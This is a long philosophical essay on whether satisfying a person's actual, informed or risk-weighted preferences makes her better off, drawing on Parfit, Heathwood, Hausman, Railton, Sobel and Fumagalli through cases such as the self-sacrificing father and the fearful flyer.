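The method still works when people are wrong about how an option will feel, because the weights depend on what they expected when they chose, and the planner asks again once they are in the situation he has created. But he must assume that people choose the combination of feelings they want, given what they expect. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If Mollie plays out of compulsion, the planner will infer too much weight for the zone from her choices, and her honest reports of how the zone feels will not correct the error.

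The method also assumes that only a person's own states of mind ultimately matter to her, which Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge is contentious. If so, Parfit's man, whom other people deceive without his ever suspecting it, has lost nothing. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiment, the more equal allocations were worth $0.38 less to participants who knew which option the computer had turned down than to those who did not. A maximizer working from reported feelings could therefore do better for Norma by giving her the $10 and making sure she never found out that anyone could have shared it.

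## Whether satisfying a person's actual preferences makes her better off

Suppose a planner knows exactly how a woman ranks every outcome. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, the best he can do for her is bring about whatever she ranks highest.

The theory is attractive partly because people want very different things, and what is good for them seems to differ accordingly. One person might love a week alone in a mountain hut while another would hate it, and the theory explains why it would be good for one and not the other without assuming that solitude is good or bad. It also explains why a supposed good seems to do nothing for someone who doesn't care about it. If a planner decided that opera belongs in every good life and sent a man who can't stand it to the opera every week, it is hard to see how the man would benefit. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that a person's good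 must be connected with what he would find at least somewhat attractive, and that any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good." Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes this passage and considers it the best reason to hold a theory of this kind.

The theory also avoids a standard objection to hedonism. Hedonism implies that a machine that fed someone pleasant illusions all her life would give her an excellent life. The preference theory can deny this, because she may want real friends and the machine supplies only imaginary ones. Economists also favor the theory because they can measure preferences through people's choices. Heathwood reasonably replies that the ease of measuring preferences is no evidence that the theory is true.

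### The stranger on the train

The best-known counterexample comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone meets a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease. She feels for him and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and years later he is cured without her ever hearing of it. Her preference is satisfied, so on the unrestricted theory his cure makes her life go better. Parfit found this implausible, and most readers agree with him.

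A defender could accept the result, since anyone who thinks that undetected deception harms a person already believes that events she never learns about can affect how well her life goes. The natural reply is that the deception, unlike the cure, happens in her life. Parfit accordingly described a narrower version of the theory, the Success Theory, which counts only a person's preferences about her own life.

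That excludes the stranger, but Heathwood thinks it excludes too much. If what a fan wants most is for her team to win, and it wins, surely something has gone well for her, although the match was not about her. A hedonist would count her pleasure in the victory as a benefit, and it would be odd if a theory based on getting what one wants denied that she had benefited.

Another possible repair is to count a preference only if the person knows that it has come true. The fan then benefits, but the woman who never hears of the cure does not. A deceived person still misses the benefit of knowing that people are honest with him. But a father in exile may have done everything he could to give his children a good start and never hear of them again. On this version, whether they flourish or end up in prison makes no difference to how well his life has gone. Some people will accept that, but Parfit's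 Success Theory was meant to allow the opposite answer, since being a successful parent is an aim about one's own life.

Could a maximizer apply the own-life restriction if all it had was the woman's utility function? Write each outcome as a pair (a, b), where a is everything that happens in her own life and b is what happens to the stranger. If she ranks the a's in the same order whatever b is, the planner can hold b fixed, see how she ranks the a's, and follow that ranking. In the simplest case her utility function is a sum,

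u(a, b) = v(a) + w(b),

and he keeps v and throws w away. The trouble is that the outcomes do not arrive already divided into a and b. Somebody has to decide whether the result of the match belongs to the fan's life, and two planners with the same function could decide differently. This is another normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann found they could not do without.

### Preferring what is worse for oneself

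The woman on the train lost nothing by caring about the stranger, but other people knowingly give up a great deal. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, attacked theories that identify a person's interest with what he most wants to do, all things considered. He imagined a man who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive private college. The man has little money but a huge life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons all graduate and have happy lives.

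The father has obviously sacrificed himself. But he knew what he was doing, and he got the outcome he ranked highest. If what he ranks highest is best for him, he chose what was best for himself, which is not a sacrifice. The same problem arises for every act of self-sacrifice, because such an act has to be voluntary, informed, and worse for the person than something else she could have done. If a voluntary and informed choice always reveals what she most prefers, and what she most prefers is always best for her, no act can meet all three conditions, and self-sacrifice is impossible by definition.

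The economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in his 1977 article *Rational Fools*, where he called the economists' assumption "definitional egoism." Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A man acts from sympathy if hearing about torture makes him feel sick and he tries to stop it partly for his own sake. He acts from commitment if hearing about it does not make him feel any worse off, but he thinks it is wrong and acts against it at some cost to himself. A utility function built from his choices represents both in the same way.

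Holding things fixed gives a sensible answer in the father's case. If his sons were going to college either way, he would rather live, so a planner who set aside his preferences about his sons would keep him alive. Overvold proposed a restriction along these lines. But it has a more serious version of the fan's problem, because it implies that the sons' success, which the father wanted more than anything, made no difference to how well his life went.

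Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, argues that the theory needs no restriction at all, only a different way of comparing lives. Overvold's target lays the possible lives out in front of the father and asks which he prefers. Heathwood would look inside each life instead and add up how often, and how intensely, the father gets what he wants in it, minus how often and how intensely he doesn't:

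value of a life = strength of desires satisfied − strength of desires frustrated.

(He speaks of desires rather than preferences because desires can be added up. A person can desire a glass of water without comparing it to anything, whereas a preference always ranks one thing against another.) Suppose the father's wish for his sons has a strength of 100, and that if he lives, everything else he wants brings him a net 10 a year for thirty years. Dying gives him 100. If he lives, he feels guilty about the college fees for a while, gets over it, and has a long and decent life, which gives him 300 − 100 = 200. He prefers to die even though living would give him more, so he really is sacrificing something.

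Heathwood thinks people prefer the smaller of these totals all the time, even when they fully understand both. Someone may be vividly aware that a visit to the dentist would spare him a lot of misery later and still prefer not to go. Weakness explains his preference, but a person can also prefer the smaller total without being weak. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she lives in decadence and has desires to match, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes. She chooses the life of toil, knowing that the decadent life would satisfy more of her desires.

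Heathwood also considers a sacrifice that doesn't involve giving up a future. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks she ought to. All evening she prefers being there to being at the disco, so she seems to get more of what she wants at the soup kitchen. He replies that we should compare the desires she satisfies there with the ones she would have had at the disco, such as to hear a particular song or dance with a particular person, and not with how she feels about the disco while ladling soup. If she would have wanted all those things intensely and gotten them, the disco would have been better for her.

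A separate reason to add up desires rather than ask for a ranking of whole lives is that a person's ranking changes as she gets older. The same life could be the best one for her by her ranking at twenty and a poor one by her ranking at sixty. Heathwood thinks it makes no more sense to ask how good a life was overall relative to some date than to ask how long it was relative to some date.

This is a good defense of the theory, but it doesn't show that maximizing the father's utility function would make him better off. His function assigns dying a higher number than living. If those are the only two options, the maximizer will help him stage the accident, which will make him worse off on Heathwood's theory. A more powerful maximizer might find another way to pay the fees, since the father would most prefer to live and have his sons go to college. But his ranking of the original two options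 still wouldn't show which is better for him. To follow Heathwood, the maximizer would need to know every desire the father would have in each possible life and how strong it would be, and his ranking of those lives today doesn't contain that information.

### Attraction and mere motivation

Adding up satisfied desires creates another problem. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. From then on, she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. She has plenty of the drug and takes it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though going without would soon become agony. Her total of satisfied desires goes up each day, so Parfit has apparently made her much better off. He suggested counting only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one, and she would presumably prefer a life without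 the drug. But Heathwood points out that counting only global preferences brings back the problem of the father, whose global preference was to die.

Heathwood responds by distinguishing two kinds of desire. He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who has spent the morning working and longs to go for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a badly depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and Gosling goes to see him instead. He wanted to go in the sense that he chose to and nobody forced him, but in another sense he didn't want to at all. Heathwood calls the first kind of wanting a behavioral desire, which is just a disposition to try to get something. The second kind is genuine attraction, where the thing appeals to a person and she looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. He thinks only genuine attraction matters to wellbeing.

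This deals with the addict if, as Parfit's description suggests, the drug doesn't appeal to her and she simply takes it. She is then like a man imagined by Warren Quinn who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, for no reason and with no interest in hearing anything. Turning on another radio doesn't make him better off. If the drug does appeal to her, Heathwood accepts that Parfit has benefited her. The case has none of the usual harms of addiction, so it is more like introducing somebody to a new hobby.

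The distinction also allows for everyday sacrifices. Suppose two friends both crave the last slice of pizza. One says she is full and lets the other have it, and she goes on preferring that he got it even though she craves it all evening. Eating it was what appealed to her, so she acted against her own interest. Heathwood adds that real cases are more complicated. If she would have enjoyed watching her friend eat it and felt guilty about taking it herself, giving it away may have been best for her. That seems right, and it is an advantage over theories that exclude every preference based on a person's ideals.

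A man who spends a month resisting cigarettes is a harder test. He chooses not to smoke at every moment, so by a behavioral standard he always got what he wanted most and had a wonderful month. He would say it was awful, because he craved cigarettes and abstained only because it would be good for him later. If he then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, he has gained nothing from quitting.

Heathwood considers the objection that his theory leaves out too much. One example is a being that plays chess to win but finds nothing appealing and doesn't mind losing. Heathwood denies that winning makes it better off, and compares it to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. He suspects that people who disagree are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. His answer is harder to accept for a severely depressed woman who gets up, feeds her children and goes to work without finding any of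 it appealing. Heathwood can say that she benefits from being spared whatever she is averse to, but it seems a stretch to say that she gets no other benefit from her children's being fed, which she works so hard for.

The restriction does not fully settle Mollie's case. The machine zone clearly attracts her, so her hours in it count toward her well-being. What she wants for her savings and her son presumably attracts her too, and the theory requires adding all of this up.

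A utility function based on a person's choices represents her desires only in the behavioral sense, in which the option she would choose is by definition the one she most wants. Two people can have the same function although one gives up the last slice gladly and the other reluctantly. Measuring desires by choices can also misjudge their strength. Heathwood takes an example from Fred Feldman in which Lois, looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum, overhears someone remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees calmly, since she is in no danger, but she would pay more to avoid being eaten than for anything else she wants that day. A planner who measured desires by what people would pay would conclude that overhearing the remark had done her an enormous amount of good, because it gave her a very strong desire that was immediately satisfied.

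In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo applies the same distinction to preferences and argues that one kind is tied to choice and the other to wellbeing. If so, people's rankings alone aren't enough for a maximizer meant to make them better off. It also needs evidence about what appeals to them, such as the reported feelings that Bernheim and colleagues collected.

### Adapted, odd and outdated preferences

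People can also want too little. An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person believes she can get. The political theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, cites Sen's examples of a destitute beggar, a landless laborer and a subjugated housewife who are all satisfied with their lives. If satisfying their preferences were all that mattered, there would be little left to do for them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded from such cases that governments should go by a list of things people ought to be able to do and be, such as living in good health, even if they have learned to settle for less.

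But being satisfied with one's life is different from ranking it above the alternatives. The beggar may say he is content and still take a hot meal and a bed if someone offers them. A utility function ranks even outcomes he never expects to see, so a perfect maximizer would get him the bed because he ranks it above the pavement. For him, maximizing preferences works much better than relying on a satisfaction survey. The same applies to the fox if he would eat the grapes when someone handed them to him.

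The objection does apply where the ranking itself has changed. Suppose the housewife has come to believe that schooling isn't for women like her, and would turn it down even if it were free. A maximizer of her actual preferences will leave her unschooled. Heathwood's way of adding up desires could favor educating her, because an education would give her new interests and the means to pursue them, and these count even if she can't imagine having them now. That helps the theory, but the planner would again be overriding her present ranking.

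Not every adapted preference is suspect, either. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming has fitted what she wants to what she can do, and nobody thinks that swimming is therefore worthless to her. Elster distinguished the fox from someone who deliberately trains himself to want what is within reach. A planner would have to know how the runner and the housewife each came to have their preferences to tell the two cases apart, and a utility function doesn't include that information.

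Some aims seem pointless however a person came by them. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a talented man who likes nothing better than counting blades of grass. It seems strange that finishing each lawn should make his life go better. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that it does, provided the man can describe what he is doing in a way that lets other people see what attracts him to it. He might mention the quiet or the satisfaction of an exact total. Lin, in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, thinks it is enough that something about the activity appeals to him, even if he can't describe it in that way.

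Either answer seems defensible. Much of the resistance to saying that the grass counter benefits from getting what he wants probably comes from comparing him with the person he could have been if he had cared about mathematics or his friends. That other life might well be better for him, but it doesn't follow that he gets nothing out of this one, and stopping him from counting would hardly improve it. A maximizer of his actual preferences would give him more grass to count, but an objective list theorist will still say that he is missing most of what makes a life good.

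Satisfying a preference can also fail to benefit a person because she no longer has it. Richard Brandt, another philosopher, gave the example of his six-year-old son, who wanted to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer cares for roller coasters at fifty, the ride does him no good, however badly he once wanted it. R. M. Hare proposed counting a preference only if it is about the time at which the person has it. This is easier for a planner to apply than the other restrictions, since he only has to keep checking what the person prefers. But it excludes anything she wants to happen after her death, such as her niece inheriting her house. It also gives her a different utility function at each age, and the planner must somehow combine these functions before making any decision that affects her at more than one age.

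### Preferences as evidence

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, says that objections like these have persuaded most philosophers and welfare economists that welfare doesn't consist in satisfying actual preferences, and defends only a version of the theory that counts informed preferences. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, thinks that no version works, however well informed the preferences are, and his argument starts from the meaning of "preference".

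If preferring something meant expecting to benefit more from it, people would by definition prefer what they believed was best for them. But then the father did not prefer to die, and economists could no longer use his preferences to explain what he did. In everyday speech, a preference can conflict with duty. Jill drinks water at dinner although she prefers wine, because she promised her husband to stay sober. If wellbeing consisted in satisfying preferences of this kind, keeping a promise against one's preference would always make a person worse off. Hausman finds that implausible, even though doing the right thing isn't always good for people. Economists use a third sense, in which a person's preferences rank options by everything that matters to her. In this sense Jill prefers water, because the ranking already includes her promise. But it also includes everything else she cares about,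 even things unrelated to her own good, so there is no reason why it should track how well her life goes.

Heathwood's theory can be used to challenge the middle step. If Jill is averse to breaking her word, and doesn't keep it only out of duty, then keeping the promise satisfies a desire that counts toward her wellbeing, so it need not make her worse off. Fanciullo, though, thinks that Jill's promise doesn't appeal to her at all. In that case the theory implies that keeping it makes her worse off, which may be true. But even if Heathwood is right, wellbeing would depend on attraction and not on the all-things-considered ranking that a utility function represents, so Hausman's conclusion still holds for the maximizer.

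Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that economists can keep using preferences as evidence of wellbeing. Preferences can be good evidence even if wellbeing consists in something else, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. They are a reliable sign of what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Hersch lists three conditions for this: a person must have true beliefs about her options, be competent to judge what is good for her, and be trying to get it. A man might knowingly drink water containing arsenic because only his death will convince the authorities to shut off the poisoned supply. He meets the first two conditions but not the third.

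To tell whether a person is a good judge of her own wellbeing, an economist needs some idea of what wellbeing is. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, so economists don't have to wait for philosophers to agree on a theory. Hersch thinks this helps less than it seems to. An economist could apply a platitude directly and ignore preferences. For questions to which no platitude applies, such as whether to require health insurance, he can at best assume that people judge as well as they do in similar cases that he can check. Platitudes also support other kinds of evidence just as well as they support preferences. For example, people are often decent judges of how satisfied they are with their lives, and if their satisfaction and their preferences support different conclusions, the platitudes do not determine which to believe.

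Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, makes a more basic criticism. Hausman and McPherson would have to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of wellbeing, or at least the best evidence available, and Sarch argues that they haven't yet done so. It is hard to see how they could. Doctors can check that fevers go with infections because they have other ways to find an infection. Checking preferences against wellbeing likewise requires an independent measure of wellbeing, and any measure that goes beyond platitudes seems to require the kind of theory the evidential view was supposed to make unnecessary. Fumagalli makes much the same point, and notes that Hausman himself admits the conditions often fail.

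In many ordinary choices, satisfying a person's preference also benefits her. If Jill wants bread, knows what bread is, and is buying it for herself, then on almost any theory of wellbeing she is better off getting it. But a maximizer would need to know which of her preferences are like that one, and her utility function doesn't show this, because it puts her lunch and her promises on the same scale. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman concludes that there is little reason to satisfy people's preferences where they are not good evidence of what will benefit them. On that view, a planner who knew the father's ranking perfectly, and cared only about the father's wellbeing, would have no good reason to help him die.

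## Whether better-informed preferences close the gap

The father who died to pay his sons' college fees knew what he was doing, but many people prefer something bad for them only because they don't know what it will be like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting what would be good for them, such as pineapple, if they have never tasted it and would love it.

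An obvious fix is to have the maximizer satisfy a person's informed preferences instead of her actual ones. Sobel counts Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls, Hare, Railton and the economist John Harsanyi among those who have endorsed or developed this idea. It fits how people question their own desires. In a passage quoted in *Ideal Decisions* (2005), Railton observes that when someone wonders whether something she wants is really good for her, she typically feels that she knows too little about it, herself or the world.

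### Three ways to inform a preference

In 1979, Brandt proposed a test of whether a desire is rational, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy." A person would repeatedly and vividly call the relevant information to mind. Any desire she still had afterward would count as rational, without anyone having to judge the desire itself.

In 1982, Harsanyi defined a person's "true" preferences as the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He also wanted to leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy.

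Railton's version, from 1986, deals with a problem that crazy88 and a co-author illustrate in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her already knows, so she has no desire to look it up. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want her actual self to want. If A is the actual person and A⁺ is the same person with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning, then

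x is good for A exactly when A⁺, considering A's situation, would want A to want x.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives another reason for the change. An uneducated laborer's informed self may have learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems, but that hardly makes a difficult theorem good for the actual laborer.

The three versions can disagree about a case. Ruth has two weeks off and is terrified of flying. She could drive to a lake she quite likes, fly to Japan, which she has always wanted to see, or spend the first week on a course for nervous flyers and the second in Japan. She knows that flying is safer than driving. Suppose she pictures the safety record vividly every day for a month and her fear is just as strong, because it never depended on a belief about crashes. Her aversion has passed Brandt's test, so on his version she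 should drive to the lake. Harsanyi would consult a Ruth in the best state of mind for choosing, presumably a calm one. That Ruth doesn't need the course and would fly to Japan on the first day. If the maximizer follows her choice, the real Ruth will be terrified for the whole flight. Railton's informed Ruth doesn't need the course either, but she knows that the actual Ruth does and would want her to take it.

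Harsanyi could have the calm Ruth allow for the actual Ruth's fear, but that would be Railton's version. Railton's answer seems the best of the three, but it assumes that the informed Ruth wants the actual Ruth to have a good holiday, which his definition doesn't guarantee.

### One judge for many lives

Choosing between whole lives is harder than choosing a holiday. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable. He argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave her unable to appreciate another. He gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses knows a lot about kissing, but she can't find out what the next kiss would be like if it were her first.

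The philosopher Connie Rosati made a similar argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. Comparing licorice ice cream with peach is easy, because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. Comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because a person must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either. Rosati doubts that a judge changeable enough to appreciate both lives would have enough personality left to prefer one.

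The most promising way Sobel found to construct such a judge uses amnesia. The judge lives one life, forgets it before living the next, and at the end recovers all the memories at once. He thought this would fail too, because suddenly remembering a life alongside many others is very different from living it, and the process might drive her insane.

The worry about insanity is the weaker of the two. Gwern, who collects replies to Sobel in *Against utilitarianism*, complains that Sobel gives an ideal judge the limits of an ordinary human being. A maximizer needn't have those limits and could hold complete descriptions of every life. But the theory requires the woman's own preferences, which those descriptions don't supply. If the maximizer alters her until she can take everything in, it becomes unclear whether the preferences it reads are still hers.

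The premise that she must live a life to judge it is also doubtful. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, thinks she could assess a life from facts about it without adopting its point of view. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, adds that living a life can distort a person's judgment of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. Similarly, a version of Mollie with vivid experience of thousands of hours in the machine zone would know it better than anyone, but might be the least reliable judge of it.

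A rougher standard can still work despite these problems. Stephen Campbell, another of Gwern's sources, suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People do something like this when they choose between jobs. Such a ranking is enough to advise a woman against a bad marriage, but it probably can't settle whether the sympathetic life is better than the obtuse one.

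### The order of learning

Even if a person can absorb all the facts, what she ends up wanting may depend on the order in which she learns them. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the available information permits but doesn't require. Suppose a woman would become devout and find a legal career empty if she experienced convent life first, but would become skeptical and find the convent stifling if she practiced law first. If u_π is the utility function she has after learning everything in the order π, then "her informed utility function" doesn't pick out a particular function until someone chooses π, and that choice can determine whether the function favors the convent or the law.

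The maximizer could insist on agreement across all the orders:

x is better for her than y exactly when u_π(x) > u_π(y) for every π.

A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly proposes treating two lives as incomparable if some informed selves recommend one and some the other. This is sensible, but it has the same drawback as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion for choices. The maximizer would know not to let her drink petrol, but could not rank the convent against the law firm.

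A woman's informed selves at different ages may also disagree, just as her actual rankings do. crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, borrowing the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate versions of her that developed from different ages and along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. The two authors offer this as a way for an AI system to estimate what is good for her, and admit that it may not work as a definition of what is good for her. The vote would produce an answer, but as one commenter points out, few people think a vote among different people settles how to compare their wellbeing, so it is unclear why a vote among versions of one person should settle how to compare theirs.

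### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that alter the person who makes them, such as having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what motherhood will be like for her, and it may change what she cares about most. A perfect maximizer would remove the first difficulty, because it could forecast how she would feel. But suppose it forecasts that she would be glad of whichever life she led. If M is the woman as a mother and N is the same woman without children, then

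u_M(child) > u_M(no child), and u_N(no child) > u_N(child).

Neither woman is ignorant or confused, and to ask what she would prefer with full information, we would still have to decide which of the two to inform.

Krister Bykvist concludes in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that which of two lives is better for a person depends on how she feels about each life while she is leading it, not on her preferences between them. That seems a reasonable solution, but as with Heathwood's totals of satisfied desires, the maximizer couldn't tell which life is better from either woman's ranking.

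### Informed and badly off

Better information helps by correcting mistakes, and the father didn't make one. Fanciullo points out that even a perfectly rational self might prefer to take on a harm in another person's place. Railton's version doesn't obviously help, because the father's informed self would presumably love the boys just as much and might well want his actual self to want to die for them.

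Shemmer describes a more general gap in Railton's definition. John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but he wants it for his own sake, so it tells us nothing about what is good for the neighbor. An informed self could be like John. If he wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, the natural conclusion would be that he had a perverse wish to see the other suffer. In a nastier example, a gay man's informed self has come to find homosexuality disgusting and wants the actual man to start changing his desires. Sobel worried that an informed self accustomed to a far richer existence might look on her ordinary life as people might look on their own after severe brain damage, and decide that she was better off dead. (One commenter on the LessWrong post replies that she would surely recommend raising the ordinary self to her own level, which is fair if anyone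 can do it.)

Railton could rule these cases out by requiring the informed self to be benevolent, but Shemmer rejects this requirement as circular. Being benevolent toward Ruth means wanting what is good for her, and what is good for her is what Railton was trying to define.

Rosati instead objects that a person may have no reason to care what her informed self wants. Suppose someone freely tells her friends their faults. Her informed self would need empathy to grasp how this feels to them. If she has no empathy, her informed self's wishes may seem like a stranger's and leave her unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. This objection is weaker. Sobel notes that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd for them to refuse to ask just because the desires they would form afterwards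 were alien to them. Rosati also relies on the principle that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it, and Sarch (2010) argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for that principle succeeds.

### The inner rational agent

Economists who use informed preferences usually start with what people choose and try to correct the errors. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this treats each person as having a perfectly rational agent inside, whose preferences would show if her psychology didn't get in the way. Fumagalli quotes them as saying there is "no general reason" to think such agents "exist at all." For example, a man might always take whichever dessert is nearest the till. An economist may call this an error, because a dessert's position is no reason to choose it. But after removing the effect of position, the economist has no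 evidence of whether the man prefers cake or fruit, and could name either one only by inventing a preference for him.

The critics also pose a dilemma. If error-free preferences are meant to be attitudes people actually have, psychology gives no general reason to believe they exist. If they are hypothetical, they may belong to a mind so unlike the person's own that they are little evidence of her welfare.

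In reply, Fumagalli gives up the most ambitious form of the theory, which says that a person's good depends on what she would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends only a version based on the preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgment. These preferences may be incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. A preference counts as informed in this sense if it meets certain conditions, whatever psychological process produced it.

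That is a good answer to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, since the conditions don't require an inner rational agent, but it doesn't settle what the man should have for dessert. Fumagalli follows Bernheim and Rangel in leaving such cases indeterminate, but thinks people are rarely too inconsistent for economists to work out any of their informed preferences.

Sugden has also called the hope of reconstructing informed preferences "a mirage." Fumagalli replies that economists have more than choices to go on. They can, for example, track people's eyes to see whether they noticed an option. Experiments also show that people are willing to revise circular choices once they see the circle. This reply succeeds only in part, because there is more than one way to break a circle. If a woman prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, reversing any one of these preferences leaves a consistent ranking:

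- reversing the third gives a, b, c;
- reversing the first gives b, c, a;
- reversing the second gives c, a, b.

Each has a different option at the top. She may have a firm view about which to reverse, but consistency alone doesn't supply one.

Fumagalli can answer Sobel and Rosati more easily. He doesn't require anyone to know everything, so nobody has to inhabit incompatible lives, and he notes that their criticisms apply only to the ambitious theory. Norlin had suggested a similar answer in 1995, defining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing. This meets the objection that full information is impossible. But suppose the maximizer shows the woman a perfect forecast of her marriage and she is too much in love to take it in. Her preference is then as informed as she can make it, so by this standard the marriage seems to be good for her, even though it will be miserable.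 Fumagalli could answer that love has spoiled her judgment, but then somebody would have to decide which feelings spoil a person's judgment and which are part of it.

Fumagalli's treatment of self-sacrifice is less convincing. He lists it among the cases on which defenders of the theory may disagree, and observes that rival theories have contested cases too. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the father benefited. Fumagalli's main positive argument is that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed and inconsistent ones. Someone with circular preferences, for example, can lose money each time she trades around the circle. He is no doubt right about the tendency, but recognizing those payoffs as better for her requires an idea of welfare other than preference satisfaction. The argument then supports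 using informed preferences as evidence of wellbeing, which is close to Hausman's position. None of the five objections Fumagalli sets out to answer concerns preferences that change with the life a person leads.

### Sound procedure or good ends

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should want to improve those desires first. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good for her, it is hard to see what error the extra information corrects, unless there was already a fact about what is good for her that her desires should match.

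Sobel replies, convincingly, that the information corrects the woman's picture of the marriage. She wants the marriage she falsely imagines, so in a sense she doesn't want the one she would get. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavors and vary their order. The tester can do this without knowing which flavor she will prefer, because the aim is only to give her an accurate impression of each.

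Shemmer argues that Railton's theory, on its only coherent reading, can't count vanilla ice cream as good for someone who has only ever eaten chocolate, even if her informed self has tried vanilla and likes it better. The informed self needs a reason to want vanilla for her. If the reason is that she would enjoy it more, then pleasure explains why vanilla is good for her. If the reason is that she would prefer it after tasting it, she has no such preference to satisfy, because she hasn't tasted it. Sobel would say that vanilla is plainly good for her, since it is enough that she would like it once she tried it. Sobel seems right, but the simplest explanation of why vanilla is good for her is that she would enjoy it.

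*Ideal Decisions* frames the question as a version of the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*: is something in a person's interest because her idealized self would choose it, or would her idealized self choose it because it is in her interest? On the first answer, idealization adds information and consistency to her preferences and accepts whatever results. This will prevent some mistakes, such as drinking petrol or entering certain bad marriages. But someone who cares more about others than about herself can keep the same priorities after idealization, and maximizing her informed utility function may then still make her worse off.

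On the second answer, the idealized self must choose good ends. She must be benevolent toward the actual person, and neither malice nor heroin can have shaped her advice. Sarch, quoted by Fumagalli, remarks that these theories become "unilluminating" if full information includes knowing the true theory of welfare. The maximizer would need that theory to tell which idealized self to trust, and could then apply it directly, without the person's utility function. It would still need to know that Ruth is terrified of flying, because that affects what the flight would be like for her, however she ranked flying.

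## Whether the numbers in a utility function measure amounts of wellbeing

Suppose a woman is well informed, cares only about how her own life goes, and always prefers whichever of two outcomes is better for her. Her utility function then ranks outcomes in order of her wellbeing. Maximizing it could still give her less wellbeing on average than she could have had, because its numbers also reflect how she feels about risk.

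Let w be the amount of wellbeing in an outcome, and let her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility be its square root:

u(w) = √w.

The maximizer can give her a wellbeing of 36 for certain, or toss a coin that gives her 100 on heads and 0 on tails. (These amounts already include any worry the coin would cause her.)

| | Expected wellbeing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 36 | 36 | √36 = 6 |
| Coin toss | ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

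A perfect maximizer of her utility picks the sure 36 and gives up 14 units of expected wellbeing. It would turn down the coin toss for any sure amount above 25, half the toss's average. The maximizer calculates correctly, and she would have made the same choice herself.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Whether the maximizer has failed her depends on which prospect was better for her. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, calls the claim that the best prospect for a person is the one with the greatest expected good "Bernoulli's hypothesis". If the hypothesis is true, the coin toss was better for her, and she no longer prefers what is better for her once chance is involved. If it is false, a prospect with less expected wellbeing can be better for her, and the maximizer may not have failed her.

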